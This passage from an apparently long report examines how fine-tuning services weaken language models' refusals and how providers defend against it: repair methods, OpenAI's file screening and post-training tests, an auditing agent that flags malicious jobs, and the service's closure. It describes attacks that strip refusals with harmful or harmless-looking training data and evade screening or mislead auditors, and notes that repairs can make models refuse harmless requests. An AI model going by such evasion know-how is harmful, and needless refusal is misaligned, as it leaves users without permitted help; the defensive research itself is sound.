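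The scoring formula may be part of the problem with general instructions. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers score lower than short ones. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, an answer of 100 tokens has a log probability of about −22 and an answer of ten tokens about −2. If the refusal is equally likely in both cases, the short answer gets roughly 500 million times as much weight. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their derivation that answers have similar lengths, which is reasonable for labelling film reviews but not for general instructions. Unless the training code averages over tokens, a model trained on a customer's answers of mixed length could learn mostly from the short ones.

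Antibody takes longer than ordinary training at both stages. Aligning Llama-2-7B took 5.81 hours on one A100 GPU instead of 1.00, but the provider does this only once. Each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. The paper calls this overhead minimal, but a 77% increase on every job would matter to a service that runs thousands of them.

A provider could get much of Antibody's benefit by combining two older methods, Booster and Lisa. When the researchers hardened models with Booster and then used Lisa for the customer's training, average harmful compliance over three tasks was 1.8% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.3% for Antibody. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 2.7% for the combination and 4.7% for Antibody. Antibody's task accuracy on Llama was almost 3 points higher on average. Lisa took no longer per job than ordinary training but needed about 14 gigabytes more GPU memory.

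### Repairing the finished model

A provider can also leave the customer's run unchanged and repair the model afterwards. Ten safety examples were enough to repair it in the *When Safety Routing Breaks* tests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) get similar results in *Safety at One Shot* by training the tuned model for ten more passes on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines.

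They chose the example from 256 candidates, looking for one that would move the model's behaviour on harmful requests back towards the original without changing its behaviour on the customer's task. Some examples worked better than others. After training on a hundred harmful records, a Llama-2-7B-Chat model answered 95.2% of harmful requests. Two of the three general refusals they tried reduced this to 0.0% and the third to 0.3%, while a refusal specifically about malware reduced it only to 16.4% and one about financial advice to 15.2%.

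The next table shows harmful compliance before the customer's training, after it, and after the repair.

| Model | Customer data | Before | After training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SAMSum | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful records | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SAMSum | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100 harmful records | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
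| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SAMSum | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 harmful records | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

The repair returned every model to about its original level or slightly below. It therefore cannot make up for a poor choice of base model, and the repaired Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six. The repair changed scores on the customers' tasks by no more than 0.3 points. It also worked against several kinds of customer data that the researchers had designed to counteract it.

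GPT-4.1 is the most informative case for a commercial service because the researchers repaired it through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, without access to the weights. They used ten safety examples because the interface requires at least ten records. BEA brought the same model down to 3.9%, and its MMLU score fell by about 2 points.

They argue that one example is enough because different refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction. In the four open models, 20 directions per layer accounted for 86% to 95% of the example's gradient, measured by squared size. Some of this concentration would appear with any short text, because the gradient from a text of *T* tokens has a rank of at most *T* in any layer. Better evidence comes from comparing the gradient of one general refusal with the average gradient over all 256 candidates. Their main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 on a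 scale from 0 to 1.

The result also fits the earlier evidence that customer training leaves much of the refusal mechanism in place. When safety examples are mixed into the customer's data, that data can counteract them at every update. A repair after training avoids this problem, which may be why it needs so little data. But the next round of customer training could undo the repair, so the provider would have to repeat it after every job.

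### Requirements and side effects

The methods need very different things from a provider.

| Method | Data the provider needs | What it must control | Extra work per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | A few hundred refusals | The training file | About 3% more records |
| BEA | Refusals with a secret phrase | The training file and all later prompts | About 1% more records |
| GuardSpace | A few hundred harmful requests | The weights and training code | Not reported |
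| Antibody | About 5,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer | The weights, alignment and training code | 0.46 hours instead of 0.26 |
| One-shot repair | One refusal, or ten through OpenAI | A second training job | About a minute |

None of these methods requires the base model's original alignment data, a practical advantage over choosing a model by similarity. Antibody is the only one that needs harmful answers as well as harmful requests, so the provider would have to keep thousands of those answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that Antibody still worked with 1,000 of each, but harmful compliance over three tasks rose from 1.3% to 6.4%.

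The measured loss of task accuracy varies with the test. Zhang, He and colleagues found that BEA lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on database queries from 99.4 to 91.5, but Hsiung and colleagues found no clear damage to summaries in their tests of BEA. In the GuardSpace experiments, SafeInstr lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 4.5 points but raised Gemma's by 6.4.

A bigger gap in the evidence is whether a protected model might start to refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples made models reject safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. The main experiments on GuardSpace, Antibody and one-shot repair measure accuracy on the customer's task, and a mathematics problem is very unlikely to look harmful. A model could keep its full score on GSM8K and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

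Checking whether the model refuses harmless requests matters most for one-shot repair, because this method trains a model ten times on the same refusal, and Llama-3.1-8B ended up refusing more often than it had originally. Zhang, He and colleagues found that a variant that adds the safety direction directly to the weights can cause such refusals. Above 1.2 times the standard strength, the model began refusing harmless requests so often that its task performance fell sharply. Below 0.8 times, the variant did not fully restore refusals. They also found that using more safety examples in the repair added little safety and noticeably reduced task performance.

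The tests also provide the least evidence about customers who train on general instructions, who probably need protection most. The GuardSpace and one-shot experiments used narrower tasks such as mathematics, summaries and database queries. SafeInstr and Antibody were tested on general instructions, but with either method the models still answered about a quarter of harmful requests. Apart from GPT-4.1, nearly all the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and many of the tests used the ageing Llama-2.

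One-shot repair takes about a minute and comes after training, so a provider could reserve it for models that fail a safety test. Customers whose models pass would then avoid any extra refusals the repair might cause. A customer whose harmless data had weakened the model's safety behaviour could get a repaired version instead of a rejection.

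## Screening, testing and closing a service: OpenAI's fine-tuning platform

OpenAI is about to close the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues and several later groups used for their experiments. The safeguards OpenAI describes are software that screens the customer's file before training and tests the finished model afterwards, and monitoring of how people use its models. OpenAI also chose which models customers could train, and left out its newest ones.

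### Three checks on a job

Screening begins when a customer starts a job. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a program that grades the model's answers. According to OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, both the training file and a smaller test file must pass an automated check, which takes longer for large files. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without waiting.

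If a training file fails screening, the fine-tuning job fails too. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the error message, which gives two possible reasons for the rejection. Either too many examples violate OpenAI's usage policies, or the file attempts to create outputs that would. The customer had run every record through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them, so the service probably applies a further test, perhaps to the file as a whole. Such a test is harder to game because customers can't run it themselves, but this also means that honest customers can't find the offending records.

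In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer reports the same error for data they describe as clean and free of forbidden topics. Someone replying in the thread complains that OpenAI can block a dataset a month after the customer has paid to perfect it. These complaints come from people whose jobs failed, so they can't show how often the screening makes mistakes.

The second check comes after training, when OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, propaganda and sensitive data, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. The "illicit" category, which covers advice on committing crimes, such as how to shoplift, is the closest to most tests of harmful compliance. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail in any one category.

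The customer then gets a message naming the failed categories. OpenAI suggests using these to decide what to retrain. It also recommends its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as a guide to what training data to add. In effect, it asks the customer to write safety examples. Unlike Microsoft's advice to review the data, this gives a customer whose records are harmless a change to make.

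OpenAI does not state the thresholds in the guide, but they evidently allow some weakening of safety behaviour. Zhang, He and colleagues could still use their tuned GPT-4.1 even though it answered 12.4% of harmful requests. The test results have also been inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same seed and settings, and the new model failed although the earlier one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

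The third check, on how people use a model, is the hardest to assess for tuned models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes software that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. A business can also attach an anonymous identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI introduced this system for GPT-5 and later models, but customers could train only older ones. OpenAI does not say whether the same software covers a tuned GPT-4.1. It does warn that any organisation whose suspicious activity violates its policies may lose its account.

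### The models customers could train

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared how the large developers protect their models. At the time, OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, and reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. All four models were released in April 2025. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning of GPT-5, which was already its leading model.

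OpenAI never offered GPT-5 or its successors for self-serve fine-tuning. When it announced the platform's closure in May 2026, it confirmed that it would add no new models in the meantime, as Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI was due to shut down o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, along with their tuned versions, on 23 October 2026, leaving only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini available for fine-tuning.

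Keeping a model off the fine-tuning platform is the bluntest form of model choice a provider has. Customer training can't weaken the refusals of a model that customers can't train, and this protection doesn't depend on the accuracy of any filter or test. But it doesn't show which models keep their refusals best, and there is no public evidence on whether GPT-4.1 keeps its refusals better or worse than GPT-5 would have. OpenAI's guides do not explain why the newer models were missing, and the reason could as easily be cost or engineering effort as safety. Honest customers still had to train one of the models on offer, and for them the checks before and after training mattered just as much.

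### An agent that audits the whole job

Outside researchers have shown that harmless-looking data can pass checks like these. One example is *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini offered a possible response, which was to have a language model investigate each job before the provider deployed the result. Schulman works at Thinking Machines, which also provides fine-tuning.

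The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with no special training for the task. It could examine the customer's data, the original model and the tuned one, and it had six tools:

- reading single records from the customer's file
- getting a summary of the whole file from other models, so that it missed nothing
- putting the same question to the original and the tuned model and comparing the answers
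- running Qi and colleagues' test of 330 harmful requests
- running that test in a version adapted to what it had found in the data
- writing and running computer code

The auditor could use these in any order and for any number of turns before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a cut-off and treats any job at or above it as malicious.

Egler and colleagues tried this on 13 models that they had tuned through OpenAI's service, eight using known attacks and five using honest data. They ran 20 audits per model with each set of tools, and more than 1,400 audits in all. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates on the honest jobs.

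| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful-request test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Customer data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The first two rows roughly correspond to a provider only testing the finished model or only inspecting the data. Either check alone caught about a fifth of the malicious jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The auditor did much better when it could read the data and then design tests based on what it found. With all its tools it caught 56.2%, and it detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

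An audit took several minutes and cost about $1 when the auditor could only read the data and question the two models. This weaker set-up caught 20.3%. The full set of tools costs more, but Egler and colleagues do not say how much. Their average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the $1 audit added less than 1%. It would have added 3 to 6% to the smaller jobs that Fraser and colleagues ran for $17 to $38.

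The researchers also had a lead auditor read ten separate audits and then investigate further. Using only the data and the models' answers to questions, the auditors together caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. At the same prices, this method would cost at least $10 a job, about 8% of the average bill in the study but a quarter to a half or more of the bill for one of Fraser and colleagues' jobs.

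### Ten thousand honest jobs

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor that checks 10,000 honest jobs wrongly accuses 100 customers. How many of its alarms are correct depends on how common malicious jobs are. If *h* is the number of honest jobs and *m* the number of malicious ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.562*m* / (0.562*m* + 0.01*h*)

If 10 malicious jobs arrived alongside the 10,000 honest ones, the auditor would catch five or six of them, and only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. With 100 malicious jobs, 36% would be. Most alarms would be correct only if there were at least 178 malicious jobs, or about one in every 57 jobs. No provider has published the real proportion, but one that high would be surprising.

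A provider therefore could not sensibly ban everyone the auditor flags, but it could have staff review the flagged jobs. If each review took an hour, the 100 false alarms would occupy one person for two and a half weeks, which seems affordable for a large company. The 44% of malicious jobs that raise no alarm are a bigger problem, since a banned attacker can try again under another name.

The 1% false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits of honest models. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from 3 to about 540 false alarms in 10,000 jobs. Even that is too narrow, because the audits covered only five datasets, 20 times each. The detection rate also depends heavily on the cut-off. Moving the cut-off from 9 to 10 removes the one false alarm but lowers detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%.

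The five honest datasets were also unusual. Egler and colleagues chose some to be difficult, including one in Kashmiri and one of insecure computer code written for teaching, so the rate on everyday business data might be lower. It could also be much higher for particular trades. The auditor gave high risk scores to a model trained on a public dataset about proteins and disease, because it mistook the records for false medical information. A service with many biotechnology customers could repeatedly flag the same firms. Filters that check records one at a time also flag harmless data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of the records in HelpSteer, another of the honest datasets, including a passage on why people fear death.

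Some of the high scores for honest jobs were reasonable warnings. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful, and Qi and colleagues had shown that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. An alarm on such a job counted as an error because the study was testing whether auditors could identify malicious customers. A provider that wants to protect the public would still want the warning, but it should respond by offering to repair the customer's model and leaving the account alone. An auditor would be more useful to a provider if it scored the damage and the likely intent separately.

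An audit can also raise a false alarm. A sufficiently skilled auditor can find a trick prompt that makes even an undamaged model misbehave, and might then blame the customer's training. Trying the same prompt on both the tuned model and the original helps prevent this mistake.

Egler and colleagues don't consider their auditor ready for use, because attackers would still get past it often. A current model would probably catch more malicious jobs than Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models. The choice of model made some difference in the study. With the cheap set of tools, Sonnet caught 20.3% of malicious jobs and OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. But attackers can also use better models, and they can design data to mislead the auditor. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

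### How the service is closing

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026 and is carrying it out in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
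| 6 January 2027 | New jobs end for everyone |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, with their tuned versions |

Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. In May that seemed likely to be a long time, because GPT-4.1 had no retirement date. One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months' warning. OpenAI announced the retirement date on 14 October, three months in advance. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the resulting model for eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity, which it says is possible in some cases.

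Three months is half the minimum notice OpenAI promises on the same page for generally available models, though it makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI does not say it is using the exception, and the page gives no reason for the date.

OpenAI said it was closing the service because demand was falling. In an email to developers, which Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It added, "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and said it was therefore seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. The quoted passage contains nothing about safety. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and another customer on the forum suspected a shortage of computing power. Nobody outside the company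 knows how much any of these factors mattered.

The closure affects safety whatever the motive. From the first day, a would-be attacker could no longer open a new account and start training. Customers who replace a tuned model with instructions in a prompt don't change the weights, so the model keeps its original refusal behaviour. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, and customers who follow that advice also move to a generation of models whose requests OpenAI says it monitors.

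### What other providers offer

Closing OpenAI's own service does not by itself end the fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, because customers can still train them through Microsoft. Microsoft offered GPT-4.1 for fine-tuning in the spring of 2026. In February 2026, it extended the training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, as its employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. According to the post, hundreds of customers had sent trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. Microsoft had already promised in 2025 to keep tuned models running for a time after their base model retires.

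The table summarises what customers could train at four providers. The dates differ because providers often change what they offer, and the latest descriptions come from different times.

| Provider | Models | Checks described | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers | Screening of files, 13-category test of the tuned model | December 2026 |
| Microsoft | Several OpenAI models, and open-weight models such as Llama-3.3-70B | Screening of files, simulated conversations with the tuned model | Spring 2026 |
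| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro | "Safety mitigations", not specified | Late 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | "Safety mitigations", not specified | Late 2025 |

The entries for Google and Amazon come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon of Claude. Anthropic allowed training only of an old, small model, whereas Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time of the comparison, and so relied much more on its checks.

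Microsoft also hosts open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A customer who trains Llama on Microsoft's service goes through the company's checks, but could avoid them by training the same model on rented machines. The checks can also leave an honest customer without a model. When Microsoft's screening rejects a file, it gives the customer a list of the harm categories and doesn't charge for the failed job.

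*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes one such case. Ayala's organisation had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but its job failed because 70 records triggered the check for violence. The records were for a classifier, and Ayala said they were essential. A company building software to detect violent posts will often be in this position, and could easily give up on the service and train an open-weight model itself.

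### Where the customers go

Closing a service could make matters worse if a customer leaves for an open-weight model. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open-weight models it listed, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b and models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and others. When a customer trains one of these on its own machines, nobody screens the data or blocks a damaged model, and the customer may not think to test it.

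Whether closing a service reduces the number of unsafe tuned models depends on how many customers make that move. Let *a* be the share of jobs on the screened service that end in an unsafe model despite the checks, *b* the share among unscreened jobs on open-weight models, and *s* the share of customers who move from one to the other. If everyone else stops fine-tuning, closing the service helps when

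*s* < *a*/*b*

With invented figures of 2% for *a* and 20% for *b*, the closure does good as long as fewer than one customer in ten moves. Better checks lower *a* and so weaken the case for closing. The inequality counts models and ignores how many people use each one, but it shows why the share of customers who move matters.

There appear to be no public figures on where OpenAI's customers have gone. The limited evidence suggests that most have not turned to open-weight models. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications. Voss argues that a few firms, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, with their own specialists and hardware, while almost everyone else has moved to improving the prompts, tools and tests around an unchanged model. Voss thinks OpenAI's decision did not cause this split. Rinat Abdullin,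 an AI consultant whom Sawers also quotes, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

These are opinions from people with something to sell. Arize and Tessl, the company that published Sawers's article, both sell products that serve the approach Voss says is winning. Their account agrees with OpenAI's explanation, though, and a customer who used fine-tuning mainly to get the right tone or format can plausibly now get it from a prompt. A customer who needs a small, cheap model for one narrow task has more reason to train an open-weight one. Sign-up figures from the companies that host such models, before and after May 2026, would help to settle the question.

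The calculation is different for deliberate attackers, who could always have used an open-weight model. A hosted service helps them only if its models are more capable than the ones they can download. That was a real concern when GPT-4.1 was new, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models have probably overtaken it, so ending access to it takes little away from attackers. OpenAI's decision not to offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 and its successors probably denied attackers more than the closure does, and did so without sending any existing customer elsewhere.

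The closure will also make commercial fine-tuning harder to study. After 6 January 2027, outside researchers will depend on what Microsoft still allows if they want to repeat experiments like those of Qi and colleagues on a closed-weight OpenAI model.
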